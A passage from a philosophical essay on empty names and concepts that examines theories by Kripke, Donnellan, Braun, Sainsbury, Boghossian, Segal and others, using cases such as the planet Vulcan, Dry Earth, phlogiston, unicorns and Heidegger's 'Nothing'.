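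But Kripke distinguishes using a description to settle what a name refers to from using it to give the name's meaning. Le Verrier may have done only the first. If so, "Vulcan" was supposed to refer to the same planet in every possible situation we describe, even one where a different planet disturbs Mercury. Those who think the name's meaning is a description can try to get this result by adding "actually", as in "the planet that actually disturbs Mercury". But then anyone in a slightly different possible world who believed that Vulcan was hot would have a belief about our world, which is implausible.

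Kripke holds that sentences with empty names do not express propositions, his word for contents. If a sentence expresses a proposition, we should be able to say of any possible world whether the proposition would be true there. One possible solar system might have a ball of iron inside Mercury's orbit, and another a ball of rock that formed from quite different material, each disturbing Mercury by the right amount. Nothing settles which of them would have been Vulcan, so we cannot say in which of these worlds "Vulcan exists" would be true. On his view, Le Verrier expressed no proposition with "Vulcan is a planet", though he still had his general belief about a planet and we know what sort of thing he was trying to say.

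That makes it hard to explain why "Vulcan does not exist" is true. Kripke admits that he does not know exactly what to say. His tentative answer starts from remarks about the beasts in Lewis Carroll's poem, such as "whatever bandersnatches may be, certainly there are none in Dubuque". Someone can say this without knowing what would make an animal a bandersnatch. Kripke suggests that the speaker is denying that there is a true proposition of a certain form, without assuming that any proposition of that form exists.

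Schwarz, in *Kripke on empty names*, replies that Kripke chose convenient examples. "I've had breakfast on Vulcan today" seems false, at least if the speaker had breakfast on Earth. And an astronomer in 1870 who was undecided about the planet could sensibly have said, "If Le Verrier's explanation is correct, we will eventually observe Vulcan." The astronomer would not have been presupposing that the name referred, and would have made no mistake. Schwarz proposes that "Vulcan is smaller than Mercury" may be false in every possible world, while the astronomer's conditional is true in some and false in others. This is a good reason to doubt that sentences with "Vulcan" have no truth conditions, but it does not settle what Le Verrier thought, because "There is a largest prime" is also false in every possible world. Schwarz agrees that such patterns of truth and falsity are not plausibly what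 people say.

### A chain that leads to no planet

Keith Donnellan, another critic of descriptions, tried to explain denials of existence by the history of a name. In *Speaking of nothing* (1974), he imagined tracing a speaker's use of a name back through the events that explain it. The history of "Neptune" leads to a planet. The history of "Vulcan" leads from the newspapers to Le Verrier, and from him to some calculations and a doctor's letter, but never to a planet. Donnellan said that such a history ends in a block, and that "Vulcan does not exist" is true if and only if the name's history ends in one.

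Donnellan agreed with Kripke about positive sentences. Murphy (2014), in *keith donnellan on causal reference*, discusses Donnellan's example "Santa Claus will come tonight". Donnellan thought this sentence expressed no genuine proposition, although "According to the legend, Santa Claus will come tonight" is true. So Le Verrier did not have the thought he tried to express with "Vulcan is a planet", but we can truly say that according to his theory Vulcan was a planet.

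It is not obvious what counts as a block. The history of "Vulcan" leads to real things, including Mercury's orbit and the curvature of spacetime that causes its excess precession. "Santa Claus", as Kripke notes, goes back to a real Saint Nicholas, yet Santa Claus is a mythical character. The answer depends on which links in the history matter. Bianchi and Bonanini (2014), in *Is there room for reference borrowing in Donnellan's historical explanation theory*, argue that Donnellan and Kripke would disagree about this. For Kripke, speakers normally borrow a name's reference from the people they learned it from. For Donnellan, what matters on each occasion is whom or what the speaker has in mind.

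The difference might matter for James Craig Watson, one of the two astronomers who thought they saw Vulcan in 1878. A rival argued that Watson had seen a known star. If the rival was right, and Watson had in mind the red point of light he had seen when he said "Vulcan is red", Donnellan's account suggests that he referred to the star. Kripke could say that Watson was talking about the star, but that the name "Vulcan" still referred to nothing.

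Donnellan's rule may specify when "Vulcan does not exist" is true without giving the sentence's meaning. Suppose the planet had existed but nobody had noticed anything odd about Mercury. Then nobody would have introduced the name, and no history would have led from it to the planet, but the planet would still have existed. Kripke uses the same sort of case to reject the idea that denying someone's existence just means "The chain goes nowhere". He also rejects the simpler translation "The name has no referent", which counts against the solution Frege suggested.

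### Contents with gaps

John Stuart Mill held that a name's only job is to stand for its bearer. David Braun defends a modern form of this view, and in *Empty names, fictional names, mythical names* he uses the term "Millianism" for it. On this view, the content of "Neptune is a planet" contains Neptune itself. Braun accepts that the content of "Vulcan is a planet" has nothing in the corresponding place, but says that it is a content all the same. In the notation that Walters uses in *Braun Defended*, with empty braces for the gap, it would be:

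⟨{}, being a planet⟩

Braun counts this as false, because nothing fills the gap and has the property. The content of "Vulcan does not exist" is ⟨⟨{}, exists⟩, NEG⟩, where NEG stands for negation. It is true because what it negates is false. So we can say that Le Verrier had a false thought without appealing to a description or a mysterious kind of planet.

On Braun's theory, "Pegasus is a planet" has exactly the same content as "Vulcan is a planet", because neither name contributes anything. "Pegasus does not exist" and "Vulcan does not exist" also have the same content. Le Verrier presumably believed that Vulcan existed and that Pegasus did not. If so, the theory implies that he accepted a content and its negation, even though he had not reasoned badly.

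Braun replies that people can believe the same content in different ways. Le Verrier held one belief in a way connected with Mercury and the other in a way connected with winged horses. Millians need to say something like this anyway, because on their view "Hesperus is a planet" and "Phosphorus is a planet" also have the same content. Those sentences are both about Venus, so it makes some sense that a person who believes them believes the same thing twice, but Vulcan and Pegasus have nothing to do with each other. If the way of believing explains why an astronomer took a telescope to an eclipse, and the content is the same for a planet and a horse, the content hardly seems to be what he was thinking.

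Zuzanna Gnatek objected that "Vulcan does not exist" and "Ossian does not exist" cannot have the same content, since they would differ in truth in a possible world where only Vulcan existed. Braun's defenders can answer with a distinction that Kripke draws. If there had been a planet Vulcan, the sentence "Vulcan does not exist" would have had a different content, one that included the planet. That is a fact about the language people would have spoken there, and it doesn't follow that the gappy content our sentence actually has would have been false.

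### A condition that nothing meets

Sainsbury accepts that "Vulcan" is a genuine name with no bearer, but denies that names get their meaning either from bearers or from descriptions. A false sentence is meaningful because there is a condition for its being true, even though the world does not meet it. Similarly, he says, a name needs a condition for referring to something, which may or may not be met:

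For all *x*, "Vulcan" refers to *x* if and only if *x* = Vulcan.

In ordinary logic, this would prove that Vulcan exists. We could put "Vulcan" in place of *x*, and since "Vulcan = Vulcan" is treated as true, it would follow that "Vulcan" refers to Vulcan, and so to something. Sainsbury therefore uses free logic, which permits names without bearers. "Vulcan is Vulcan" can still be true in positive free logic, and is neither true nor false in Fregean free logic. Sainsbury chooses negative free logic, in which it is false, along with every other simple sentence that contains an empty name. "'Vulcan' refers to Vulcan" is then false too. The condition above remains true, because nothing is identical to Vulcan and the name refers to nothing.

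On Sainsbury's theory, as on Braun's, "Vulcan is a planet" is false, and "Vulcan does not exist" is true because it negates a falsehood. But Sainsbury gives "Vulcan" and "Pegasus" different reference conditions, so Le Verrier could consistently believe in Vulcan and not in Pegasus, and his thought had a content of its own. The theory also keeps Kripke's idea that a name is tied to a particular thing, if to anything, rather than to whatever fits a description.

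For Sainsbury, a simple statement with an empty name is false, so its negation is true. Dumitru and Kroon (2008), in *What to Say When There Is Nothing to Talk About*, object that this makes "Vulcan is not a planet" true for the same reason as "Vulcan does not exist". This does not seem a serious problem, because we could say that Vulcan is not a planet and add that there is no such thing. Their other examples are more troublesome. "Vulcan was a planet posited to explain certain astronomical phenomena" seems historically true, and it helps to explain why "Vulcan does not exist" is true, but Sainsbury must count it as false. We can rephrase it as "Astronomers posited that there was a planet, Vulcan", which puts the name inside a report of what they supposed. But Dumitru and Kroon doubt that we can always do this. Someone might say, "Vulcan, the planet in that paper by Le Verrier we've been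 reading, does not exist." The speaker seems to identify Vulcan and deny its existence in the same sentence.

Dumitru and Kroon also ask what speakers know when they know a name's reference condition. If an astronomer had asked which planet "Vulcan" named, it would not have helped to answer that it named a planet if and only if that planet was Vulcan. People who use a name usually have some idea how to find out what it refers to and whether it refers at all. Dumitru and Kroon suspect that an account of this knowledge would bring Sainsbury's theory closer to its rivals. Sainsbury does not aim to analyse what understanding is, which is a reasonable limit for a theory of meaning but leaves much about Le Verrier's state of mind unexplained.

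### A planet that does not exist

Followers of Meinong can say much more simply that Le Verrier was thinking about Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. On their view, "Vulcan does not exist" is true because Vulcan lacks the property of existing, just as "Vulcan is cold" might be true because it lacks heat. It is harder to say which non-existent objects there are. The simplest principle is that for any set of properties, there is an object with exactly those properties. But if the set includes existing and being a planet inside Mercury's orbit, the principle implies that there is a Vulcan that exists, which astronomers should have found.

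Terence Parsons restricts the principle to what he calls nuclear properties, which belong to a thing's nature. His list of nuclear properties includes being blue and being a mountain, but not existing. Being a planet is presumably nuclear too. If so, Le Verrier had a thought about Vulcan and was right that it was a planet, but wrong that it existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the distinction between nuclear and other properties is unclear, and that Parsons's principle still produces an object that is both square and non-square.

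The differing calculations of Vulcan's orbit raise a further problem. Le Verrier kept revising the orbit, and in 1862 two other astronomers calculated its period, one as 17 days and 13 hours and the other as 19 days and 22 hours. If an object's properties determine which object it is, objects with different periods are different objects. The astronomers would then have been right about different planets, when they were surely disagreeing about one. Parsons could reply that Vulcan has only the properties on which they all agreed.

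Graham Priest's view works better here. He holds that a non-existent object has the properties people ascribe to it, but has them in the possible worlds that match their ideas, and not necessarily in the actual world. Le Verrier and his colleagues could therefore have had conflicting ideas about the same object, which in the actual world is not a planet. But if Vulcan is not hot, round or anywhere near the Sun, it is hard to see what made them all think about that object rather than some other. Anyone who agrees with Russell that everything exists will reject both theories.

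### Pretending to name, and failing to

Conan Doyle also used a name that referred to nobody, "Sherlock Holmes", but he knew it. Kripke holds that a writer of fiction pretends that the names refer to real people and that the sentences are about them. Le Verrier was not pretending, so an unsuccessful search counted against his claim, whereas failing to find Holmes in London would not have shown that Conan Doyle was wrong. The name "Vulcan" was later used in fiction too. When *Star Trek* fans say that Vulcan is hot, they mean that it is hot according to the series, so they are not repeating Le Verrier's mistake.

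In *Reference and Existence* (2013), Kripke argues that fiction cannot test theories of how names refer, because whatever a name needs in order to refer, a storyteller can pretend that the name in the story has it. This is convincing, but it makes names introduced by mistake, such as "Vulcan", more important as examples. If every empty name were like "Holmes", we could explain them all as part of a pretence. Kripke thinks that his account of pretence also applies to mistakes, with suitable changes. But someone who makes a mistake is trying to say something, so it is more surprising to be told that they have failed to than to be told that a storyteller was only pretending.

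We sometimes talk about fictional characters from outside the story, as when we say that Conan Doyle invented Holmes. Kripke takes such remarks at face value. He holds that a fictional character is an abstract thing that really exists because people have written certain works, much as a nation exists because of what people do. He says the same about mythical gods, and reports a conversation about Moloch, a pagan god mentioned in the Bible. A biblical scholar had argued that there was no such god, because "Moloch" was really a word for a kind of sacrifice. When Kripke explained this to a friend, the friend replied that of course there was no such god. The friend thought he meant that no real god was called Moloch, but the scholar had claimed that there was not even a mythical one.

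Nathan Salmon and others extend this treatment to Vulcan. On their view, Le Verrier's theory created an abstract object, a mythical planet, and "Vulcan" refers to it. Le Verrier had a false thought about a particular thing, because he took an abstract object for a planet. Someone who writes to Sherlock Holmes for help, believing him to be a real detective, makes a similar mistake. "Vulcan was posited to explain Mercury's orbit" is no longer a problem, because it is about the abstract object. But "Vulcan does not exist" is strictly false, since that object exists. Defenders say that people use the sentence to mean that Vulcan is not a real planet. A historian of astronomy might plausibly mean this, but it is less plausible that an astronomer does when he gives up the search and concludes that there is nothing there.

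It is also strange that Le Verrier should have created something by making a mistake about what already existed, since he was trying to name a planet, not invent one. And if his theory created the abstract object Vulcan, he must have been thinking about the supposed planet before that object existed. Those early thoughts need some other content, which could be a description or a content with a gap. Dumitru and Kroon note that Salmon also accepts contents with gaps in some cases.

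## Can there be a concept of a kind that has no instances?

The concepts of a golden mountain and of a bachelor over three metres tall have no instances, but it is clear what would fall under them because they are built from simpler concepts. Anyone who knows what gold and mountains are knows what would count as a golden mountain. The two concepts also differ in content because their parts differ. Besson (2012), in *Empty Natural Kind Terms and Dry-Earth*, gives the example of yellow grass. In a world with grass and yellow things but no yellow grass, the phrase would still have a meaning.

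A complex concept has content only if its parts do, so the harder question is whether a simple concept can have no instances. The difficult cases are concepts of natural kinds, such as gold, water and tigers, whose instances share an underlying nature. People thought about gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and fool's gold is also yellow and shiny, so samples seem to settle what "gold" applies to. If there had been no samples, it is hard to see what the word could have meant.

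### From Twin Earth to Dry Earth

Putnam's Twin Earth, where a speaker's internally identical double uses "water" for a different liquid, is the main reason for thinking that samples matter so much. In *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, Boghossian (1997) sets out what an externalist must assume to conclude from this story that the two speakers have different concepts. One assumption is that both speakers intend the word to name a natural kind. Another is that the word expresses a simple concept, since a concept built from others would get its application from its parts. The externalist must also assume that a concept determines what it applies to, wherever the thinker is. Defenders of narrow content reject this last assumption.

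In Boghossian's Dry Earth thought experiment, the liquid in the lakes and taps is an illusion, but the inhabitants use the word "water" as confidently as we do. Boghossian admits that this is far-fetched, but says it differs from what happened with phlogiston mainly in how pervasive the mistake is. He argues that an externalist has no good account of what concept the inhabitants express by "water".

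People on Dry Earth might use "water" to express a complex concept, such as that of the clear, tasteless liquid in the rivers and taps. Boghossian finds this plausible, but thinks that externalists can't accept it. Externalists already hold that "water" expresses a simple concept on Earth, and people on Dry Earth use the word in exactly the same way when they reason. Whether a concept has parts should depend on how the thinker's mind is organised, not on what the thinker's surroundings contain.

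Perhaps, then, the word "water" on Dry Earth expresses a simple concept. It can't be our concept, or that of anyone else who has a liquid to talk about, because externalists distinguish these concepts by the liquids they apply to. But samples normally determine what such a concept applies to, and Dry Earth has none, so nothing determines what would make "Water is wet" true there. Boghossian concludes that externalists must say that the word expresses no concept. Externalism alone does not imply this, because a word could express one concept when it refers to something and a different concept when it doesn't. Boghossian reaches the conclusion by ruling out each candidate for the second concept.

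### Learning from an armchair that water exists

Boghossian's target is people who combine externalism with the view that we can know what we are thinking without investigating the world. If they are right, he argues, someone called Oscar, who knows no chemistry, could reason as follows:

1. If I have the concept of water, then water exists.
2. I have the concept of water.
3. So water exists.

Oscar can know step 2 by reflecting on his own thoughts. If the argument about Dry Earth works, he can know step 1 by thinking about imaginary planets. He could then learn, without investigating the world, that there is water, or at least that there has been some. That is absurd, so either externalism or the view about self-knowledge must be rejected, though Boghossian does not say which.

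Oscar might have learned the concept from other people without ever coming across water. Boghossian replies that Oscar could then conclude only that either water exists or other people who have the concept exist, and that he should not be able to learn even this by reflection alone.

Stephen Schiffer suggested a comparison with toothache. People seem to know without investigation that they have toothache, and that nobody has toothache without teeth, but they can't discover by reflection that there are teeth. So perhaps someone can know both premises of an argument in this way and not its conclusion. Boghossian answers that people know in this way only that they have a toothachy pain. If a toothless person insisted on having toothache, we would not have to agree. This answer is convincing about teeth, but an externalist could similarly say about water that Oscar knows by reflection only that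 he seems to be having a thought of a certain sort. That reply has a serious drawback, because it means that people cannot always tell by reflection whether they are thinking anything.

Externalists give up less if they deny that Oscar can know step 1. *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* argues that the Twin Earth story does not support the claim that people must have interacted with water to have the concept. According to *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Brains in Vats*, Oscar would also need to know that water has an underlying nature rather than being a merely superficial kind, and he can't know that without investigation. The stones that people call jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every lake had likewise turned out to contain a different liquid, we might have decided that "water" applied to anything that looked and tasted right, including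 the liquid on Twin Earth. Boghossian can reply that externalists still have to say what "water" would express if it referred to nothing.

### What "water" could mean on Dry Earth

Korman (2006), in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, replies that externalism is a view about natural kinds, so externalists can say what they like about words that fail to name one. On his account, speakers have unspoken intentions about how to use a word depending on how things turn out. If the stuff in the lakes is all of one chemical kind, they intend "water" to apply only to that kind. If it is a mixture, they intend the word to apply to anything that seems like water. They have a further intention for the case in which the lakes are empty. People on Earth and Dry Earth have the same intentions, and their surroundings determine which intention takes effect.

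Perhaps speakers intend the word to express a description if the lakes are empty. Boghossian objected that surroundings can't determine whether a concept has parts, and Korman offers two counterexamples. Suppose someone picks up "H2O" by ear, as if it were spelled "aichtuwo", and knows only that it is a name for water. By deference, they use the chemists' complex concept, which has hydrogen and oxygen as parts. An internal double living among people who use the same sound as a simple name would use a simple concept instead. Korman also imagines stipulating that a word "F" expresses the simple concept of two if there are aliens, and the complex concept of the even prime if there are not.

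These examples make it plausible that a word's meaning can have parts that the speaker knows nothing about. They are less convincing about thoughts, because it is not obvious that someone who uses "F" without knowing whether there are aliens has thought about primes. Gerken (2007), in *A False Dilemma for Anti-Individualism*, makes a similar point with the example of a boy, Jimmy. One teacher tells him that oxygen exists on Earth, and another tells him that phlogiston does, but neither teacher describes the substance. Jimmy learns and uses the two words in the same way, so it would be strange if only his thoughts about phlogiston contained a description.

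Besson grants that a description makes sense for jade, because it can capture what the two minerals have in common, but objects that it is ad hoc where there is nothing to describe. This seems too harsh. People on Dry Earth agree about how water is supposed to look and taste, and a description can capture that whether or not anything fits it. But it is still odd that two people who reach for a glass in the same frame of mind should have thoughts with different structures because of what is in the lakes. Korman's conditional intentions explain why the word might apply to different things on the two planets, but not why the thoughts would differ in structure.

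Korman suspects externalists will prefer to say the concept on Dry Earth is simple but empty. They then have to say what it would apply to. Korman asks us to suppose that Earth has never had any water, that the illusion wears off, and that years later a liquid with all the expected properties starts to fall as rain. He thinks this liquid would be water. Other externalists think nothing could fall under the concept. Tom Stoneham, for example, suggested that empty kind words stand for the property of being identical with nothing.

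Besson points out that if "water" and "phlogiston" both stood for that property on Dry Earth, they would refer to the same thing, although they seem to have different meanings. Sanford Goldberg, who has a similar view, replies that the words play different roles in people's thinking. Besson considers this a substantial concession to internalism, because these roles do not depend on the surroundings. Alternatively, "water" could refer to a particular kind that has no samples, much as "dodo" arguably still refers to a kind that has died out. But people once saw dodos, whereas people on Dry Earth have no more connection with our water than with the liquid on Twin Earth. It would not help to suppose that their word refers to a different empty kind, because nobody could say what its molecules would be like.

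Besson concludes that externalists cannot give these words a meaning, and suggests they could try accepting that the words have none. Cappelen observes that Evans and McDowell were happy with such consequences, while others, including Gabriel Segal, took them as a reason to look for an alternative to externalism.

Externalists have another option if they put less weight on samples. Gerken imagines two communities that both believe in phlogiston. Scientists in one think it plays a part in burning but not in corrosion, and scientists in the other think the reverse. Annika learns the word in one community, and her internal double learns it in the other. Both know only that phlogiston is a substance of scientific interest, and each defers to the local scientists. They therefore have different concepts, although there is no phlogiston in either place. This means that content can depend on surroundings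 without depending on samples. Gerken is following Burge's arguments about deference, and he points out that Burge accepted that someone could have beliefs about water even if there were no water.

This is probably the best reply for an externalist, but it only explains how Annika gets a concept that other people already have. The scientists' own concept presumably comes from their theory. Gerken denies that it just means "whatever fits the theory", since good scientists allow that they may have described a substance wrongly. That is fair, but if there is no substance to describe, it is hard to see what else in the theory could give the word its content.

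### Ghosts, the ether and what people did

Segal argues that we have to credit people with empty concepts, because otherwise we can't explain what they did. His main example is the Fang, who live mostly in Gabon and Cameroon and believe in ancestral spirits called bekong. If a hunted animal disappears into a bush, they may take this as a sign from a spirit. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer found that people who hear a story about the powers of one ghost assume that most or all ghosts have them, which is how people usually reason about natural kinds. Boyer also studied how people acquire such concepts, which would be hard to do without assuming that people have them.

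In a similar case from the history of science, physicists once believed that light needed a medium, the ether, to travel through. The Michelson–Morley experiment gave them a reason to doubt this, and eventually they decided that the ether was unnecessary. It is natural to say that they believed in the ether and then stopped, which requires them to have had a concept of it throughout. Philosophers who deny that there was any such concept have to explain the physicists' behaviour in some other way, and whether they can is disputed.

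Segal then argues that concepts that do have instances must share this kind of content. He uses the illness ME, whose cause was disputed when he was writing, and imagines two possible outcomes of the research. In one, doctors trace the illness to a single virus. In the other, they find many unrelated causes and conclude that there was never one condition to name. In each case a doctor tells a patient called Peter that he has ME, and Peter takes time off work. We need to credit the second Peter with a concept to explain why he stays at home. Segal argues that whatever gives him the concept, such as his brain, his symptoms and his talk with the doctor, is also present in the first case, which differs only in having a virus. So the first Peter has the same concept, and this content does not depend on there being a virus.

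However, adding something to a situation can take a property away. An only child stops being an only child when a sister is born. An externalist can therefore say that the absence of a virus helps to determine which concept the second Peter has, and Sarah Sawyer has defended externalism along these lines. Segal accepts that such a reply is coherent but finds it implausible. He points out that psychologists who study how children acquire concepts do not usually care whether those concepts apply to anything. This is some evidence that the two Peters share something that matters to psychology. But as Gerken notes, this evidence counts only against externalists who think that people can't have a concept of a kind unless the kind exists.

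### Phlogiston

In 1669 Johann Becher proposed that wood consists of ash and an oily earth that escapes when the wood burns. In the eighteenth century Georg Stahl renamed this substance phlogiston and extended the theory to metals. When chemists heated a metal in air, it often turned into a powder called a calx, which Stahl attributed to a loss of phlogiston. Smelters could turn the calx back into metal by heating it with charcoal, which was supposed to be rich in phlogiston. On this theory, a candle went out under a jar because the air could take up no more phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier later explained the same facts by saying that things combine with oxygen when they burn. A calx is a metal combined with oxygen, and charcoal turns it back into metal by removing the oxygen.

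Phlogiston was supposed to be a single substance that all combustible things contain and that makes them able to burn. No such substance exists, so some of what the earlier chemists said was plainly false, such as that metals contain phlogiston and lose it when they turn into a calx. Defining phlogiston as whatever burning things give off would be too simple, since burning wood gives off carbon dioxide and steam.

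Other remarks are harder to classify. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury with a large lens and collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", because he thought air without phlogiston could absorb the most phlogiston from the candle. The gas was oxygen. Priestley later put a mouse in it, which lived for half an hour, about twice as long as he expected in the same amount of ordinary air.

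Whether mice really live longer in dephlogisticated air depends on what the phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to. If it meant air from which phlogiston had been removed, it referred to nothing, because there was no phlogiston to remove. But if Priestley was talking about the gas in his jar, he was talking about oxygen and was right. In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that Priestley referred to oxygen when he reported what happened to the mouse, and to nothing when he explained what the gas was according to the theory. This would explain how Lavoisier could learn from Priestley's experiments while rejecting his theory. It also implies that the reference of Priestley's phrase kept changing without his noticing, which an externalist will find easier to accept than an internalist will.

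Finding something that "phlogiston" itself could refer to is harder. Some chemists, including Priestley for a time, identified it with the inflammable gas that metals give off in acid, which is hydrogen. In the early 1780s Priestley heated a calx of lead in this gas. The gas disappeared and lead remained, so the calx seemed to have absorbed phlogiston and become a metal. If "phlogiston" referred to hydrogen, it was true that phlogiston turns this calx into lead, although it does so by combining with oxygen from the calx to form water. But it was still false that lead contains phlogiston, because lead does not contain hydrogen. Electrons are another candidate, since metals lose electrons when they combine with oxygen. Neither hydrogen nor electrons do most of what phlogiston was supposed to do, and chemists' use of the word does not favour one over the other. So it seems better to say that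 "phlogiston" referred to nothing, even if some phrases containing it did refer.

*Conceptual Corruption (2022)* asks whether chemists lost the concept of phlogiston when they gave up the theory, and raises the objection that people still need the concept to say that there is no such thing. Kripke's remarks about bandersnatches suggest that a person can deny that they exist without having much of a concept of them. But a chemist who denies that phlogiston exists can also say what it was supposed to do and which experiments count against it, which is good evidence that the word has some content.

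### Could there have been unicorns?

Kripke argued that there are no unicorns and could not have been any, though it is natural to think there could have been. An animal that looked just like a tiger but was a reptile inside would not be a tiger, so looking right is not enough to belong to a species. The stories about unicorns describe the horn and the horse-like body, but not the internal structure or the ancestry. Two possible species could both fit the stories, one related to horses and the other to lizards. As with the two planets that might have been Vulcan, nothing determines which species would have been the unicorns, and Kripke concluded that neither would have been. Finding the bones of one-horned horses would not show that there had been unicorns, unless the stories were originally about those animals.

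This argument depends on taking "unicorn" as a word for a particular species. Kripke contrasted it with "shmunicorn", a word for a species with the right surface characteristics, and doubted that medieval people used "unicorn" in that way. Segal, in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, objects that this is a factual claim about medieval usage for which Kripke gave no evidence. A bestiary that Segal dates to the twelfth century describes two sorts of unicorn. One is a small, swift animal like a young goat, which hunters can catch only with the help of a virgin. The other has the body of a horse, the feet of an elephant and the tail of a stag, and nobody can catch it alive. Segal concludes that in its broad use the word meant any four-footed animal with one horn. Unicorns in that sense could have existed, and some do exist, since the Indian rhinoceros has one horn.

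Segal and the anthropologist Scott Atran also surveyed Maya people in Yucatán about a local bird, the chachalaca. They asked whether birds in a distant land that looked, moved and sounded exactly like chachalacas, but had different ancestors, would be chachalacas. Twenty people said yes, seventeen said no and four said maybe. Segal thinks this supports the view that ordinary words for animals do not depend on a hidden nature. But this was only a pilot study, and slightly fewer than half of the respondents said yes. The survey is better evidence that people disagree about such cases than that Kripke was wrong about them.

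Even if Kripke was right about unicorns, other empty concepts may be different. Korman mentions hoverboards, which are defined by what they do, so anyone who built a board that hovered would have made one. Phlogiston seems more like a hoverboard than a unicorn in this respect. In one possible world, everything that burns might contain a certain substance and lose it in burning, and in another, a chemically different substance might do the same. A follower of Stahl would probably have called either substance phlogiston, because the theory was mainly about what phlogiston did.

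## Can someone merely seem to be thinking?

Chemists who believed in phlogiston could say what it was supposed to do. Someone who tries to think about a particular object in front of them, when nothing is there, may be less able to say what they are thinking about.

### The small green man

Suppose a woman hallucinates a small green man sitting on a wall, does not suspect that anything is wrong, and thinks "That man is bald." Evans and McDowell held that she has no such thought. As Aasen describes their view in *Thought Without Illusion*, it can seem to the woman exactly as though she were having a thought about a man she sees, but there is no man for her to think about.

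Their view depends on the difference between singular thoughts and thoughts that use a description. A gardener might think "The tallest rose in the garden is lovely". That thought is about whichever rose is tallest, and would have had the same content if another rose had grown taller. If the gardener instead looks at a rose and thinks "That rose is lovely", the thought is about that rose, however tall it is.

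If the woman had seen a real man, the truth of her thought would have depended on whether he was bald. If his twin brother had been on the wall instead, everything would have looked the same to her, but the truth of her thought would have depended on whether the brother was bald. So the content of her thought depends partly on which man she sees. When she sees nobody, nothing determines who would have to be bald for her thought to be true.

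If she is thinking of the man through a description, such as "the small green man on the wall", her thought could be made true by someone who has nothing to do with her hallucination. A real small green man, who is bald, could be hiding in the ivy at exactly that spot. The description would fit him, so a thought that used it would be true. But she would not have been right about him when she thought "That man is bald", because she has never noticed him. He is like Kripke's detective, who happens to fit the Sherlock Holmes stories although they are not about him.

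Evans held that people can think about a particular thing only if they know which thing it is, and that seeing something is normally one way of knowing this. He and McDowell took the content to include a way of thinking of the man, not the man himself, whom Russell would have included. On their view, this way of thinking is rather like one of Frege's senses, except that nobody could think in that way unless the man existed.

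McDowell also opposed the view, which he traced to Descartes, that everything in a person's mind could be just as it is even if there were no outside world. He argued that if this were so, it would be a mystery how any thought could be about particular things in the world. He therefore accepted disjunctivism, which Gerken describes as the view that seeing an apple and hallucinating one share no type of mental state that would help to explain anything.

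The woman still has other thoughts during the illusion. Her belief that there is a small green man on the wall is false, but it has content because it does not depend on any particular man existing. She can also think "That wall is high", because the wall is real. So Evans and McDowell deny her only the thoughts that she could not have unless the man existed.

Most people never consider that they might be wrong about whether they are thinking, and Aasen suggests that this is why the idea of merely seeming to think is so counterintuitive. But nobody would expect to notice an illusion of thought while having one, so not noticing any is only weak evidence that they never happen.

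### Heidegger's Nothing

Carnap had arrived at a similar idea half a century earlier, without appealing to hallucinations. In a 1929 lecture, the German philosopher Martin Heidegger asked about "the Nothing" and declared that the Nothing "nothings". Carnap complained that nobody had given this verb a meaning, and that "nothing" is not a name. "Nothing is outside" means that there is no *x* such that *x* is outside, not that a thing called Nothing is outside. Lewis Carroll joked about the same mistake, with characters who take "nobody" to be the name of a person.

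Carnap also held, as a general test for meaning, that a sentence means only as much as people could verify. As Cappelen explains, Carnap used this test to dismiss ethics as well as metaphysics. On his view, if there are ways to check whether something is good, calling it good is a factual claim and not a value judgement. If there are none, the word "good" means nothing.

Few philosophers now accept the test, but Cappelen argues that the charge of nonsense never depended on it. Suppose words get their content from how people use them, from conventions, or from a history that leads back to a thing. A speaker can be wrong about any of these, and so about whether a word has content. This argument is convincing for words, but to extend it to thoughts, Cappelen also needs the claim that a thought's content depends on such conditions, which some internalists would deny.

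Carnap knew that his conclusion would seem strange, because many intelligent people had spent their lives on metaphysics. He thought they were trying to express an attitude towards life, which artists do better. He wrote, "Metaphysicians are musicians without musical ability." But people who enjoy a symphony do not usually think they have learned that something is so, and Carnap's explanation does not account for why Heidegger's readers do, or why they argue about what follows from it.

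It also doesn't show that Heidegger had no thought to express. He connected the Nothing with an experience of anxiety in which everything ordinary seems to slip away, so a sympathetic reader could try to explain the odd verb through that experience. Cappelen takes no position on Heidegger, because doing so would require a careful study of the texts.

According to Humphries, philosophers accused one another of talking nonsense through most of the twentieth century, and Dearden coined the term "illusions of meaning" for the error they alleged. Philosophy Now's *Do Philosophers Talk Nonsense* points out that a reader could easily mistake gibberish for a technical discussion of an unfamiliar subject, and asks whether people can make the same mistake about their own words. The two mistakes seem different, because the reader assumes that somebody else knows what the words mean, and Heidegger could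 not have assumed this about a verb he was using in a new way.

### Is nonsense a kind of sense?

Carnap thought that meaningful words could also form nonsense if someone combined them wrongly. His example was "Caesar is a prime number". People and numbers belong to different logical types, so he held that the rules of language do not allow us to call a person prime.

The American philosophers Cora Diamond and James Conant reject this explanation. To say why the combination is forbidden, Carnap has to say what "Caesar" and "prime number" mean in the sentence and how they would fit together. That makes it sound as if the sentence expressed an illogical thought that we are not allowed to think. Diamond and Conant hold that there is only one kind of nonsense, which results from somebody's failure to give a word a meaning. Bogucki (2023) calls this the austere view in *The Riddle of Understanding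 Nonsense*. We could decide that a "prime number" is a person whose loyalties nobody can divide, and then "Caesar is a prime number" might be true. Until someone makes a decision like this, the sentence expresses no more of a thought than "blahbedy red" does.

Diamond questions the seemingly obvious claim that the words in the sentence about Caesar have their usual meanings. She thinks we can use general rules of English to work out what a word contributes to a sentence only if the sentence makes sense. "Venus is more massive than Mercury" does make sense, so we can use the rules to work out that "Venus" refers to a planet here and that "is more massive than" expresses a relation. In another sentence, "Venus" might not be a name at all.

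Diamond and Conant take this view from Frege and from Wittgenstein's early book, the *Tractatus*. Wittgenstein wrote there that anyone who understood him would eventually recognise his sentences as nonsensical, after using them as a ladder to climb beyond them. Many readers have assumed that the nonsense was meant to convey deep truths that cannot be put into words. The contributors to Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000), who include Diamond and Conant, mostly think that he was trying to cure people of confusions rather than state a theory. If so, readers should realise by the end of the book that they only seemed to understand it.

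The austere view makes illusions of thought more important. If there are no illogical thoughts, people who seem to be having one must be having some other thought or none. Diamond holds that to understand such people, we have to go along in imagination with the idea that they mean something.

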